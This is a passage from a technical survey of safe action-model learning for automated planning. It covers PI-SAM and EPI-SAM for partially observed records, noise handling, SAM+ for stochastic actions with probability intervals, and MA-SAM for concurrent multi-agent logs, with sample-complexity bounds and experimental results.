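The learners described so far need records that show every fact correctly, but many logs are incomplete and contain errors. A driver may note where the truck is at each stop but not whether the package is on board, and a sensor may give a wrong reading. Le, Juba and Stern (2024), in *Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability*, extended SAM to records in which some states lack some facts. They still assume that the records list every action, that the facts shown are correct, and that the planner knows the whole initial state of the new problem.

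### Why missing facts mislead SAM

SAM treats a literal as false if it is missing from the recorded state, but in a record with gaps the literal may be true and unobserved. Suppose a log entry for Load(package, truck, B) omits the truck's position before loading and shows the truck at B afterwards. SAM removes "truck at *place*" from the preconditions because the earlier state lacks it, and adds it to the effects because it appears only in the later state. In the resulting model, loading a package moves the truck to the package. If the truck is at A and the package is at B, a planner could propose loading at B without first driving the truck there.

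Deleting a precondition only when the record shows that it was false fixes the example, but the learner is still not safe. Suppose again that loading switches on a warning light, and that the only record shows the light off before loading and does not show it afterwards. The record proves that loading does not require the light to be on, so the learner deletes that precondition. Its model then allows loading with the light off and wrongly predicts that the light will stay off.

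### PI-SAM

Partial Information SAM (PI-SAM) uses a literal in a recorded step only if the record shows its value both immediately before and after the action. In other respects, it works like SAM.

The safety argument also follows SAM's, but because some facts are hidden, it needs a new reason why any effect that PI-SAM misses is still a precondition. PI-SAM deletes a literal from an action's preconditions only if, in some step, the literal is observed to be false before the action and its value is also observed afterwards. If the literal is an effect, it is true afterwards, so PI-SAM adds it to the effects in the same step.

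The running time is proportional to the number of recorded steps times the number of facts, but PI-SAM may need far more records than SAM. If no record of an action shows a certain fact on both sides, the fact and its negation both remain preconditions, and the model never allows the action. When every record hides a fact, no safe learner can do better, as Le and colleagues point out, because the action might require the fact or its negation. (A fact that the planning vocabulary cannot express at all is a different problem, since the learner has no literal to keep as a precondition.)

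A bound on the data therefore needs an assumption about what the records hide. Le and colleagues adapt one from Loizos Michael's theory of learning from partial information and call it η-bounded concealment. Whenever an agent takes an action while a literal that the action does not require is false, the record must show that fact both before and after the action with probability at least η. PI-SAM is then approximately complete if the number of trajectories satisfies

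m ≥ (1/(ε·η)) · ( 2 ln 3 · |A| · |F| + ln(1/δ) ),

where |A| is the number of actions and |F| the number of facts. This is SAM's bound divided by η. A trajectory that would have refuted an inadequate model now does so with probability η or more, instead of with certainty. For actions with parameters, SAM's count S takes the place of |A|·|F|.

If each fact is visible with probability p, independently of the others, then η = p². (The paper's own example defines α as the chance of hiding a fact and gives α² as the chance of seeing it on both sides, which should be (1−α)².) For the delivery domain with ε = δ = 0.05, the bound grows as follows:

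| Chance of seeing each fact | η | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 412 |
| 50% | 0.25 | about 1,650 |
| 30% | 0.09 | about 4,570 |
| 10% | 0.01 | about 41,100 |

The assumption allows gaps that are not random, but it rules out systematic blind spots. Suppose workers scan each package on its shelf before loading it but never scan the empty shelf afterwards. The records then never show whether the package is at *place* after a loading, so η is zero and PI-SAM never allows loading, however long the log is.

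### EPI-SAM

Extended PI-SAM (EPI-SAM) also learns from the steps that PI-SAM ignores. Suppose that loading really has nothing to do with the warning light, and that three records each show the light on one side only:

| Light before loading | Light after loading | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| off | not shown | loading does not require the light to be on |
| not shown | off | loading does not switch the light on |
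| not shown | on | loading does not switch the light off |

PI-SAM learns nothing about the light from these records. EPI-SAM infers that loading does not change the light. The light must therefore have been on before loading in the third record, so loading does not require it to be off either.

EPI-SAM can also reason across several steps. If the light is off before a loading, unseen after it, and on after the drive that follows, one of the two actions must have switched it on. EPI-SAM applies three rules to any stretch of actions that ends with a literal visibly true:

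1. If the literal was false at the start, at least one action in the stretch has it as an effect.
2. The last action does not make the literal false.
3. If an earlier action makes the literal false, a later one makes it true again.

An ordinary action model cannot express that "loading or driving switches on the light". EPI-SAM therefore produces a conformant planning problem, whose solution must work under every possibility that the records leave open. For each action and literal, the problem includes a hidden fact that determines whether the literal is an effect of the action. Suppose the light is off, the goal is to have it on, and other records show that the truck can start a drive with the light on or off. Loading and then driving is a solution, because the light will be on at the end whichever action switches it on. If the agent can observe facts during execution, a contingent planner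 can instead produce a plan that branches on what the agent observes.

Learning takes time proportional to |A|·|F| times the number of recorded steps. This excludes the time needed to solve the conformant problem, which is generally harder than classical planning.

Le and colleagues also claim that EPI-SAM is the strongest possible algorithm, meaning that any algorithm that solves a problem EPI-SAM cannot must be unsafe. They prove that for every precondition EPI-SAM keeps, some model consistent with the records requires it. This proof supports the claim when EPI-SAM is compared with learners that output an ordinary action model, but the claim is false in general because EPI-SAM handles uncertainty about preconditions separately from uncertainty about effects.

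The loading and the drive provide a counterexample if they are the only record. Loading may have switched on the light or left it off, so driving might require the light to be on or might require it to be off. EPI-SAM keeps both preconditions, so its planning problem never allows the drive. But the domain is deterministic, so repeating the two actions is certain to work in a new problem with the same, fully recorded initial state. A program that only replayed recorded plans would therefore safely solve this new problem, which EPI-SAM cannot solve.

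*Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2026) characterizes, with proofs, when records with partial information about states and actions are enough to learn a domain equivalent to the real one. PI-SAM has a weaker guarantee, but its model is safe whichever facts the records omit.

### Tests with most facts hidden

Le and colleagues tested PI-SAM on ten standard domains against FAMA, which also accepts incomplete records but guarantees only consistency. They gave each algorithm 60 seconds and hid facts at random, 70% of them in one setting and 90% in the other. The paper lists these settings as masking probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, but those numbers must be the chances of seeing a fact, because the paper treats 1.0 as full observability.

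PI-SAM's precision was always 1.00, as its construction guarantees. With 70% of the facts hidden, FAMA's models allowed some impossible actions in seven of the ten domains, and PI-SAM's recall of preconditions was at least as high as FAMA's in all ten. The table shows the results for preconditions in six domains with 90% of the facts hidden.

| Domain | Trajectories | FAMA precision | FAMA recall | PI-SAM recall |
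|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 6 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Depot | 8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Ferry | 6 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Floortile | 9 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Parking | 8 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Transport | 9 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In the other four domains, both algorithms had a recall of 1.00, but FAMA's precision was 0.81 in Hanoi and 0.83 in N-puzzle. Le and colleagues chose the number of trajectories based on when FAMA got worse or ran out of time, so the table does not show what PI-SAM could learn from more data.

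A separate test counted the transitions that PI-SAM needed to learn the preconditions completely. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, SAM needed 6 transitions with every fact visible, while PI-SAM needed 55 with 70% hidden and 563 with 90% hidden. These numbers grow roughly as 1/p², as the bound predicts. In the main experiment, however, PI-SAM reached full recall in Sokoban with 90% hidden after five trajectories, or about 140 transitions at that domain's average of 28 steps per trajectory. This is hard to reconcile with the 563 transitions in the separate test, so the recall figures at 90% may be too high.

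Le and colleagues did not test the full version of EPI-SAM, because precision and recall do not apply directly to a conformant problem. They tested EPI-SAM*, a simplified version that outputs an ordinary action model with only the effects that are certain. EPI-SAM* improved recall by at most 0.03, and its precision was also perfect. It is still not safe, because it can leave out a real effect. Such an omission can make a plan fail, but it lowers the recall of effects and not their precision.

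### When recorded facts are wrong

PI-SAM treats every observed value as correct, and a wrong value can do more damage than a missing one. Both SAM and PI-SAM delete a precondition after a single counterexample and never restore it, so more data makes them less safe when the records are noisy. If each recorded fact is wrong with probability 1%, a real precondition has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 recorded executions and less than a 2% chance of surviving 412.

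A learner can protect itself by counting. Suppose each fact is wrong with a known probability p below one half. A real precondition will then appear false before a share p of the recorded executions. A literal that is really false before a share q of them will appear false in a share

p + q(1 − 2p).

With p = 5% and q = 20%, these shares are 5% and 23%, so the learner could delete only literals that appear false more than 10% of the time. After 1,000 executions, the chance of wrongly deleting a given real precondition is at most 0.7%, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on random fluctuations.

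More records reduce the chance of learning an unsafe model but never eliminate it. Juba and colleagues explain that random noise can produce any combination of recorded facts, including one that makes a real precondition look unnecessary. Safety can therefore hold only with high probability. When SAM learns from noise-free records, unlucky training data can only leave solvable problems without plans, but with noise it can also lead to a plan that fails.

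Juba and colleagues expect that SAM can be extended to independent random noise if the error rate is the same for every fact, or if the learner knows the rate for each fact. They base this on earlier results about learning conjunctions and do not work out the algorithms. *Can PAC Learning Algorithms Tolerate Random Attribute Noise?* (Goldman and Sloane, 1992) gave an algorithm that tolerates any shared error rate below one half, even if the learner does not know the rate.

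A shared noise rate helps because a literal that is always true appears false at that rate, and no literal appears false less often. The lowest rate at which any literal is observed to be false is therefore an estimate of the noise rate. If no literal is always true, the estimate will be too high, which only makes the learner more cautious.

### Unknown and unequal error rates

Goldman and Sloane show that random noise is nearly as harmful as malicious errors when each fact has its own unknown error rate. In that case, no algorithm can tolerate error rates above 2ε, where ε is the share of mistakes the learned rule may make.

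Juba and colleagues apply this argument to action models. Suppose the records show the gate closed before 10% of successful unloadings. One explanation could be that unloading requires an open gate and the gate was always open, but its sensor is wrong 10% of the time. Another could be that the sensor is perfect, the gate was closed 10% of the time, and unloading does not require it to be open. If these readings are independent of everything else, both explanations produce the same distribution of records, so no amount of data can distinguish them.

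Dropping the precondition is unsafe if the first explanation is true, but keeping it forbids a tenth of the possible unloadings if the second is true, which may be too many for approximate completeness. If all facts had the same error rate, the learner could compare the gate with other facts. If some other literal appeared false only 1% of the time, noise could not account for the gate's 10% rate.

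Juba and colleagues limit their impossibility claim to stochastic environments, where chance affects what happens. In a deterministic domain, a gate, for example, stays open or closed until an action changes it, so a trajectory may contain several readings of the same value. Disagreements between these readings can reveal the sensor's error rate. If gates also open and close at random, a disagreement may come from a real change instead of a sensor error.

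### Learners that weigh the evidence

Several recent learners handle noise by weighing evidence instead of eliminating models. Lamanna and Serafini's *Action Model Learning from Noisy Traces* treats preconditions, effects and observations as random variables and calculates probabilities from the records. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) learns from images that show only part of the state, choosing the model that makes the data most likely. In OHCAM, by Jewett and colleagues, each wrong prediction makes a hypothesis less probable but does not rule it out.

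Jewett and colleagues tested OHCAM on a robot arm whose perception and execution had about 5% noise. With models learned from 250 actions, the robot completed all the test tasks, which involved stacking magnetic blocks and cleaning plates. Conditional-SAM failed under the same noise, and in the blocks domain no task could be solved with its model. But OHCAM returns the most probable model, which may be wrong, so plans built on it do not have SAM's guarantee.

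The experiments in *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* show how noise can make such a learner unsafe. With an average of one wrong fact per transition, all five models for Logistics, a delivery domain, were complete but none was sound. The learner probably dropped real preconditions because noise made them appear false in a few percent of the transitions. More training data did not produce an exact model in that domain. In Gripper, where a robot carries balls between rooms, every model was sound with up to four wrong facts per transition, but most became incomplete as the noise increased.

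## Learning actions with random outcomes: SAM+

All the learners so far assume that an action always has the same result in a given state. But a robot's gripper may lift a block on one attempt and let it slip on the next, starting from the same state both times. Records of these attempts can disagree even without sensor noise, because the outcome itself is random.

Juba and Stern (2022), in *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds*, extended SAM to domains where actions have random outcomes. Their algorithm, SAM+, uses domains described in PPDDL, a probabilistic version of PDDL in which an action can have several outcomes, each with a probability. Younes, Littman and colleagues created PPDDL for a 2004 competition, which they describe in *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition* (2005). When outcomes are random,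 a fixed sequence of actions may not be enough, so a solution is a policy, which assigns an action to each state the agent may reach. Younes and colleagues point out that bad luck can keep even the best policy from reaching the goal.

### Why exact safety is out of reach

A safe model, as defined earlier, must predict the next state exactly, but an action with random outcomes has no single next state. A learner also cannot determine the exact probabilities of those outcomes from a finite log. If a gripper succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts, its success probability may be 0.9, but 0.87 and 0.93 would fit the log nearly as well. Even 100 successes in a row would not prove that the gripper never fails.

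One of SAM's three inference rules also fails. SAM can no longer rule out a literal as an effect because it is false after the action, since it may be an effect that did not occur that time. SAM's safety proof depends on this rule to exclude unexpected effects. The rules about preconditions and observed changes still hold.

### A model made of intervals

Juba and Stern therefore represent uncertainty about the probabilities in their imprecise version of PPDDL, where each action has ordinary preconditions but each effect has an interval instead of a probability. Such a model represents every ordinary PPDDL model whose probabilities lie within the intervals, and it is safe if the real model is one of them. A model whose intervals all run from 0 to 1 would always be safe, but it would be as useless as a classical model that forbids every action.

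A planner can score each policy by its lowest probability of success under any model in the set, then choose the policy with the highest score. Juba and Stern call this highest score the maximin success probability.

They also assume that an action changes each fact independently of the others, with a probability that does not depend on the rest of the state. Without this assumption, a model of |A| actions and |F| facts needs |A| · 2^|F| · (2^|F| − 1) numbers, which is more than five million for five actions and ten facts. With it, 100 intervals are enough, one for each pair of action and literal.

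### From counts to intervals

SAM+ accepts trajectories from any policies, including unknown ones that sometimes miss the goal. It processes each action as follows.

1. Keep as preconditions all the literals that were true before every recorded execution, as SAM does. An action without records stays unavailable.
2. For each literal, count the executions that began with it false. Call this number n. Executions that began with the literal true cannot show whether the action brings it about.
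3. Count how many of those n executions made the literal true. Call this number k.
4. Turn the two counts into an interval, and cut it off at 0 and 1.

| What the records show | Interval for the probability |
|---|---|
| The change always occurred (k = n) | from 1 − ln(1/δ′)/n to 1 |
| It sometimes occurred | k/n ± √( ln(2/δ′) / (2n) ) |
| It never occurred (k = 0) | from 0 to ln(1/δ′)/n |

δ′ is the accepted risk that a single interval does not contain the true value. (The published conditions for the first two cases refer to executions that began with the literal being true, but the proof needs those that began with it being false.) If n is zero, the interval runs from 0 to 1, which is harmless because the literal is then a precondition and the planner never needs the interval.

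The middle formula is Hoeffding's inequality. The other two follow because a change that fails to occur with probability x occurs n times in a row with probability (1 − x)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−xn). This bound equals δ′ when x is ln(1/δ′)/n.

For the gripper, the literal is "the gripper holds the block", with n = 100 and k = 90. At δ′ = 0.05, the margin is √(ln 40 / 200), or about 0.136, so the interval runs from 0.764 to 1.

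| Attempts | Successes | Interval at δ′ = 0.05 | Interval at δ′ = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 0.764 to 1 | 0.696 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 0.857 to 0.943 | 0.836 to 0.964 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 0.886 to 0.914 | 0.880 to 0.920 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.970 to 1 | 0.924 to 1 |

A hundred times as much data makes the margin ten times smaller. For changes that always or never occur, it makes the interval a hundred times smaller.

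The last column applies to a whole model. Juba and Stern prove that if δ′ = δ/(2|F||A|), then with probability at least 1−δ, every interval contains its real probability. With ten facts, five actions and δ = 0.05, δ′ is 0.0005. The preconditions are not subject to this error, so any action that the model allows is certain to be applicable.

Suppose a policy must pick up three blocks with one attempt each. After 100 recorded attempts, the model guarantees a success probability of only 0.696³, or about 0.34. After 10,000 attempts, the guarantee rises to 0.68, close to the 0.73 that a success rate of 0.9 per attempt would give. If a slip leaves the block where it was, a policy allowed a second attempt picks up a given block with probability at least 1 − 0.304², or about 0.91, even with only the first 100 records.

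### The log must not be selected

A companion report, *An Example of the SAM+ Algorithm for Learning Action Models* (Juba and Stern, 2022), gives the example of a robot that fetches coffee on a rainy day. Leaving the office without an umbrella makes the robot wet with probability 0.9. Three of the four trajectories begin with this action, and the robot gets wet in one of those three. At δ′ = 0.1, the interval for this probability is 1/3 ± 0.71, which includes every value from 0 to 1. If each trajectory occurs 100 times, the margin shrinks to 0.07.

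The interval then runs from about 0.26 to 0.40, far below the real value of 0.9. The error comes from the sample rather than the formula, because the three trajectories would almost never occur in equal numbers by chance. Juba and Stern call equal numbers possibly unrealistic. With 895, 95 and 10 copies instead, the estimate is 0.9.

SAM's model is safe however the trajectories were chosen, but SAM+ needs data that were not selected by outcome. Many logs contain only successful plans. If someone deletes the failed runs before SAM+ learns from the log, many of the gripper's slips are lost with them, and the interval for its success probability may lie entirely above the true value. Stopping the recording after a lucky streak introduces the same kind of bias.

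### Almost as good as past behaviour

Approximate completeness also needs a new form, since a problem is no longer simply solved or unsolved. Let p be the probability that the recorded policies solve a random problem, and L the average number of steps they take. Juba and Stern prove that if the number of trajectories satisfies

m ≥ ( 4096 · |A|² · |F|³ · L² / ((1−ε)⁴ · ε⁴) ) · ln(4|F||A|/δ),

then with probability at least 1−2δ over the training data, the maximin policies solve new problems from the same source with probability at least p − ε. They may do better than the recorded policies, because the planner is free to choose better actions than those policies did.

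Much like the proof for ground actions, this proof allows a loss of ε/4 for actions that are too rare to learn and another ε/4 for preconditions that are still too strict. The remaining ε/2 covers the width of the intervals. If no interval is wider than w, the worst case differs from reality by at most w·|F| per step, and by about w·|F|·L over a whole execution. The intervals must therefore be no wider than about ε/(2|F|L), and the number of executions needed grows with the square of 1/w.

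For ten facts, five actions, ten steps and ε = δ = 0.05, the intervals can be no wider than 0.00023, and the theorem requires about 17 quadrillion trajectories. SAM's bound for a deterministic domain of that size is about 2,260. The theorem shows that the requirement is polynomial, but nobody could collect that much data. In practice the intervals are more informative, since they give a valid lower bound for any amount of data.

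The guarantee also differs from SAM's in that it bounds a success rate, so any particular case can still fail. Suppose the recorded policies delivered a drug successfully in 60% of cases. With ε = 0.05, the theorem guarantees a success rate of at least 55%. If the recorded policies had performed poorly, the guarantee would be weak. The rate is an average over problems, so if half of all problems are impossible and the policies solve the others with probability 2p, the overall rate is p.

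Before executing a policy for a single problem, an operator can check its worst-case success probability and decline to act if it is too low. If the intervals are correct, the policy will reach the goal from that problem's initial state with at least this probability. Reinforcement learning methods that subtract a penalty for uncertainty have a similar purpose, but Juba and Stern consider them poorly suited to problems with a goal to reach.

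### Conversion to ordinary PPDDL

Juba and Stern also replace each interval with a single number near its middle so that standard probabilistic planners can use the learned model. For the gripper, this number is 0.9. An ordinary PPDDL model cannot represent how uncertain a number is, so the conversion forbids an action wherever a relevant interval is still too wide. It does this by keeping the literal as a precondition until the log contains enough executions that began with the literal false.

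In the domain with ten facts and five actions, with ε = δ = 0.05 and policies of up to ten steps, a change that always or never occurred requires about 33,700 executions, and one that sometimes occurred requires about 326 million. Until there are enough executions, the gripper could not pick up anything under the converted model. The coffee example leaves out these extra preconditions.

A change that never occurred receives a small positive probability, which produces some odd models. In the coffee example, leaving the office without an umbrella gives the user coffee with probability 0.01. A planner could therefore rely on a small chance of success from a plan that only involves leaving the office.

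That plan also contradicts the published safety theorem for converted models, which limits the learned success probability to (1 + ε) times the real one, since the real probability is zero and the learned one is positive. The narrow intervals do ensure that the learned probability exceeds the real one by at most ε, which is all that the last theorem requires of them. Under that theorem, the best policy in the converted model solves new problems with probability at least p − 3ε, if the planner considers policies of up to L/ε steps. Juba and Stern state the same number of trajectories as before, although such long policies need narrower intervals. By the steps of their proof, the number should grow by a further factor of 1/ε², which is 400 at ε = 0.05.

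### When changes happen together

The independence assumption fails for the gripper as soon as the model also records where the block is. Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling (2007), in *Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains*, give a rule for picking up a block from a table. With probability 0.8 the block is in the hand and no longer on the table, and with probability 0.2 nothing changes. SAM+ would estimate both changes correctly at about 0.8 and then combine them as if they were separate events:

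| Outcome | Real probability | With independent changes |
|---|---|---|
| In the hand, off the table | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| In the hand, still on the table | 0 | 0.16 |
| Not in the hand, off the table | 0 | 0.16 |
| Nothing changes | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The model assigns nearly a third of the probability to states that cannot occur, and more data will not correct this. Here it underestimates the probability of a successful pickup, so the error only makes it too pessimistic.

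Assuming independence can also overestimate a policy's chance of success. Suppose a robot's arm always knocks over exactly one of ten glasses, each equally often, and the goal is to finish the movement with all ten standing. The learned interval for each glass's probability of falling settles around 0.1. Under independence, all ten stay standing with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, but the policy never succeeds. The worst-case success probability that an operator would rely on is therefore too high, even though every interval contains the true probability for its glass.

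Juba and Stern suggest treating a small group of dependent facts as one variable with several values. This would solve the problem in the pickup example, where the block's position could be a variable with the values "in the hand" and "on the table". It would not help much with the glasses, because their joint variable would have 1,024 values.

Deng and Juba (2026), in *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning*, instead assume that each action has only a few possible outcomes, but they let an outcome change any number of facts together. The pickup has two outcomes and the glasses have ten. Their algorithm needs polynomial time and data when the number of outcomes is bounded by a constant. It allows actions only in states where its model of the outcomes is accurate, and it keeps a form of approximate completeness. In their 2023 workshop version, Deng and Juba wrote that the few-outcomes assumption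 covers the benchmark domains of stochastic planning, but in the 2026 paper they more cautiously write "many benchmark domains".

Joint outcomes are harder to count than single changes, because different outcomes can lead to the same state. In an example from Pasula and colleagues, painting a block that is already painted and wet changes nothing, whether or not the painting succeeds. They also show that a tall stack of blocks can topple into too many arrangements for a short list of outcomes to be realistic. Their learner, which has no safety guarantee, groups such rare results together as noise.

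Bramblett, Karia and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities*, learn joint outcomes by giving an AI agent tasks in a simulator and recording what happens. When they asked a robot arm controlled by a language model to put a green block on a yellow one, it succeeded about 6% of the time and picked up the entire tower 40% of the time. Their cautious model does not generalise beyond the states in which they have tried a task. Its probabilities are observed frequencies, which are guaranteed to be correct only in the limit of infinitely many samples. It has no intervals like those of SAM+ to show how far a frequency from a finite number of trials may be from the true probability.

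## Learning when several agents act at once

In all the records discussed so far, each step contained a single action, which must have caused every change in that step. When several agents act at once, a step often contains several actions. For example, if three customers use an online shop between two snapshots of its database, the log shows three actions and one combined result, and a learner has to work out which action caused which change.

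In *Safe Learning of Multi-Agent Action Models from Concurrent Joint Action Observations*, Mordoch and colleagues present two algorithms for this problem in deterministic domains, MA-SAM (Multi-Agent SAM) and MA-SAM+. They know of only one earlier algorithm for learning action models of teams, Lammas, which extends ARMS and requires the agents to take turns.

### Planning for a team

In cooperative multi-agent planning, several agents work towards a common goal. Torreño, Onaindia and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Planning*, give an example in which one truck takes raw materials to a storage facility, a second truck takes them on to a factory, and the factory makes the product. MA-PDDL, the multi-agent version of PDDL, lists each agent's actions with their preconditions and effects. Many of the field's test problems come from a 2015 contest, which Komenda, Stolba and Kovacs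 (2016) describe in *The International Competition of Distributed and Multiagent Planners (CoDMAP)*.

A joint action specifies what each agent does in one step, and an agent may do nothing. Mordoch and colleagues assume that one controller plans for the whole team, and that the log records every fact and which agent took which action.

When agents take turns, SAM needs almost no changes. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Planning with Black-Box Agents by Learning Action Models* (Mordoch, Portnoy and colleagues, 2022) treats the team as a single "super agent" and adds the acting agent's name as a parameter of each action. SAM's guarantees still hold, and the number of trajectories it needs grows only linearly with the number of agents.

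### Which action caused the change?

The online shop example comes from Mordoch and colleagues. In one step, the first customer buys item 1, the second rates item 2, and the third browses item 1. Item 1 is marked as not yet browsed before the step and as browsed after it.

The rating cannot be the cause because item 1 is not one of its parameters. Buying and browsing both involve item 1, so either of them could have changed the mark, or both. Whether the learner can find out depends on what else the log contains:

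| Other records | What follows |
|---|---|
| A customer buys item 4, which is still marked as not browsed afterwards | Buying does not change the mark, so browsing does |
| A customer browses item 5 while nobody else acts, and its mark changes | Browsing changes the mark, but buying might too |
| Customers only ever buy an item while another customer is browsing it, and its mark changes each time | The cause remains unknown |

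The first record is the most useful because it answers the question for both actions, even if other customers are acting at the same time. An effect of buying would have appeared whatever they did.

### How MA-SAM learns

Preconditions are no harder to learn than with a single agent. All the agents in a step start from the same state, so a literal that is false in that state is not a precondition of any action taken in the step. MA-SAM deletes that literal from the preconditions of every action in the step whose parameters include the literal's objects.

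Effects are harder. If a literal is false after the step, none of the actions has it as an effect. But if it has just become true, the learner knows only that at least one of the relevant actions caused it. MA-SAM records this as a clause, much as E-SAM does when one object fills two parameters of an action. The first step in the shop yields

"browsed" is an effect of buying, or "browsed" is an effect of browsing.

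The purchase of item 4 adds the clause that "browsed" is not an effect of buying. Unit propagation then reduces the first clause to its second half.

After processing the last record, MA-SAM keeps an observed action in the model only if every literal about its parameters is a proven effect, a proven non-effect or a remaining precondition. The running time grows linearly with the numbers of agents, actions and triplets, and quadratically with the number of parameter-bound literals.

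The safety proof follows SAM's, except that a learned effect is known to be real because the records rule out every other possible cause. Each agent's action therefore has exactly the predicted result. Mordoch and colleagues assume that simultaneous actions do not affect each other's results, so the prediction for the joint action is also exact.

Safety does not require leaving out the whole action. E-SAM would keep a proxy action for buying items that already have the mark. In 2022, Mordoch and colleagues suggested doing the same for teams, but MA-SAM does not keep proxy actions.

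As a result, additional records can make MA-SAM's model worse. In one blocks experiment, the model learned from 45 triplets included the action "stack" with one needless precondition. From the next five triplets, MA-SAM learned that the precondition was unnecessary but could not tell whether the same literal was an effect of stacking. It therefore removed "stack" from the model, and the share of test problems solved fell to zero. A learner that always returned the strongest safe model could not lose an action in this way, because new records can only reduce the number of possible worlds it has to allow for.

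### Combining actions that cannot be separated

If buying and browsing always occur together, no amount of data will separate their effects. MA-SAM then excludes both actions, so a planner cannot repeat the combination, although it always worked. No finite number of trajectories therefore guarantees approximate completeness for MA-SAM in every domain.

One way around this is to run SAM on joint actions, treating each combination of the agents' actions as a single action. Mordoch and colleagues call this method SAMoJA. It has SAM's guarantees, but a team of four agents with five actions each has 1,295 possible joint actions, and a planner could use only those that appear in the records.

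MA-SAM+ learns combinations only where it needs them:

1. Run MA-SAM and keep every action whose effects are settled.
2. For each clause that still involves an excluded action, group the actions it mentions. Also form larger groups by merging these.
3. Turn each group into a macro action, which stands for its members acting at the same time. Parameters that refer to the same object in the ambiguous literal become one parameter. Buying and browsing become "buy and browse", with two customers and one item.
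4. Give the macro action all the preconditions of its members.
5. If the macro action contains every possible cause of a change, and their parameters match, make the change an effect. If it contains only some of the possible causes, make the literal a precondition.

A planner can use "buy and browse" like any other action, and the system afterwards replaces it with its two members. Like E-SAM's proxy actions, the macro action is safe because the outcome is the same whichever member causes the change. The extra preconditions from step 5 are sometimes unnecessary. In one of the paper's examples, a macro action requires a literal that one of its members is already known to bring about.

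In the worst case, the running time of MA-SAM+ grows exponentially with the number of agents, because there can be a macro action for every combination. The published bound assumes that no macro action has more members than there are agents, but the pseudocode does not enforce this when it merges groups. Mordoch and colleagues prove that MA-SAM+ is safe, but do not bound the number of trajectories it needs.

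### Why teams need more data

The lower bound for SAM described earlier is the single-agent case of a theorem about teams of agents. In the domains constructed to prove it, every action switches on all the flags and its own marker. For a team, each informative problem starts with one flag off and requires each of κ particular agents to take a particular action.

Suppose the records never show exactly this combination of actions with that flag off. Whenever the flag did come on, at least one action from outside the combination was also taking place, and that action may have been the cause. A safe learner therefore cannot assume that the required actions would switch the flag on. It has to see most of the combinations, so the number of trajectories must grow at least in proportion to

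(1/ε) · ( N_F · N_A^κ · C(k, κ) + log(1/δ) ),

where N_F is the number of fluents, N_A the number of actions per agent, k the number of agents, and C(k, κ) the number of ways to choose κ of them.

One example has four agents with five actions each, 20 flags and ε = 0.05. As in the earlier constructions, the learner must see three quarters of the combinations, and one trajectory in five is informative.

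| Agents acting at once, κ | Combinations of actions and flag | Trajectories needed on average, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 11,250 |
| 4 | 12,500 | about 46,900 |

With κ = 1, the requirement grows linearly with team size, as it does for the super agent. The requirement is higher in the other rows only because it is unclear which agent caused a change.

### Tests on eight domains

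Mordoch and colleagues tested both algorithms on seven of the competition's domains and a new one based on the video game Overcooked, in which two agents prepare meals together. The baseline was SAM, which had to ignore every step in which more than one agent acted. The planner Fast Downward had 15 minutes for each test problem, and VAL checked the plans against the real model.

Records of simultaneous actions were hard to obtain because the multi-agent planners return one action at a time. Mordoch and colleagues merged compatible actions into joint actions, but in most domains about nine steps in ten still contained only one action, so they inserted dummy actions at random, with a probability of 65% per step. A dummy action only switches an invented fact on or off. They also added this fact to some of the goals, so that a planner could reach those goals only with a model that had learned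 about the fact.

The last two columns of the table show each learned model's recall of preconditions, with the largest training set for which the paper lists results.

| Domain | Most agents | One-action steps before dummies | After | Triplets | MA-SAM | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 4 | 90% | 10% | 70 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| Depots | 12 | 92% | 13% | 30 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| Driverlog | 8 | 95% | 10% | 80 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
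| Logistics | 7 | 76% | 12% | 100 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Rovers | 10 | 88% | 15% | 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Satellite | 10 | 98% | 34% | 70 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| Sokoban | 4 | 77% | 29% | 95 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Overcooked | 2 | 85% | 32% | 800 | 0.91 | 0.65 |

Coverage showed a similar gap. In Blocks, Satellite and Sokoban, planners solved many test problems with the models from MA-SAM and MA-SAM+, but none with SAM's. Macro actions helped most when there was little data. After ten triplets in Depots, coverage was 73% with MA-SAM+ and zero with MA-SAM. But macro actions can also overload the planner, which may be why coverage with MA-SAM+ in Satellite dropped by 45% at one point as the training data increased. In Rovers, which has 25 kinds of facts and whose actions have up to six parameters, coverage stayed below 40% for both algorithms.

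The dummy actions make these results hard to apply to real teams. Without them, a step contained 1.01 to 1.24 actions on average and never more than two. The invented fact has no parameters, so whenever it changes, every action in the step is a possible cause. Much of the ambiguity that the algorithms resolved was therefore about a fact the experimenters had added. The dummy actions also deprived SAM of most of its training data.

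Another test in Rovers varied the number of agents and used no dummy actions. MA-SAM and MA-SAM+ performed about equally well, and their clear advantage over SAM appeared mainly with four agents. Coverage usually fell as the number of agents grew, and with 16 agents none of the learned models solved any test problem.

None of these experiments tested simultaneous execution. Fast Downward is a single-agent planner, and Mordoch and colleagues split each macro action into a sequence of ordinary actions before checking the plan.

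### When agents affect each other's actions

Both algorithms assume that a joint action has exactly the combined effects of its member actions, and that no member undoes what another needs or brings about. *Representing and Planning with Interacting Actions and Privacy* (Shekhar and Brafman, 2018) describes common situations where the first assumption fails. For example, two agents can push a box that is too heavy for one. Objects on a table stay in place if two agents lift both sides together, but fall off if only one side is lifted.

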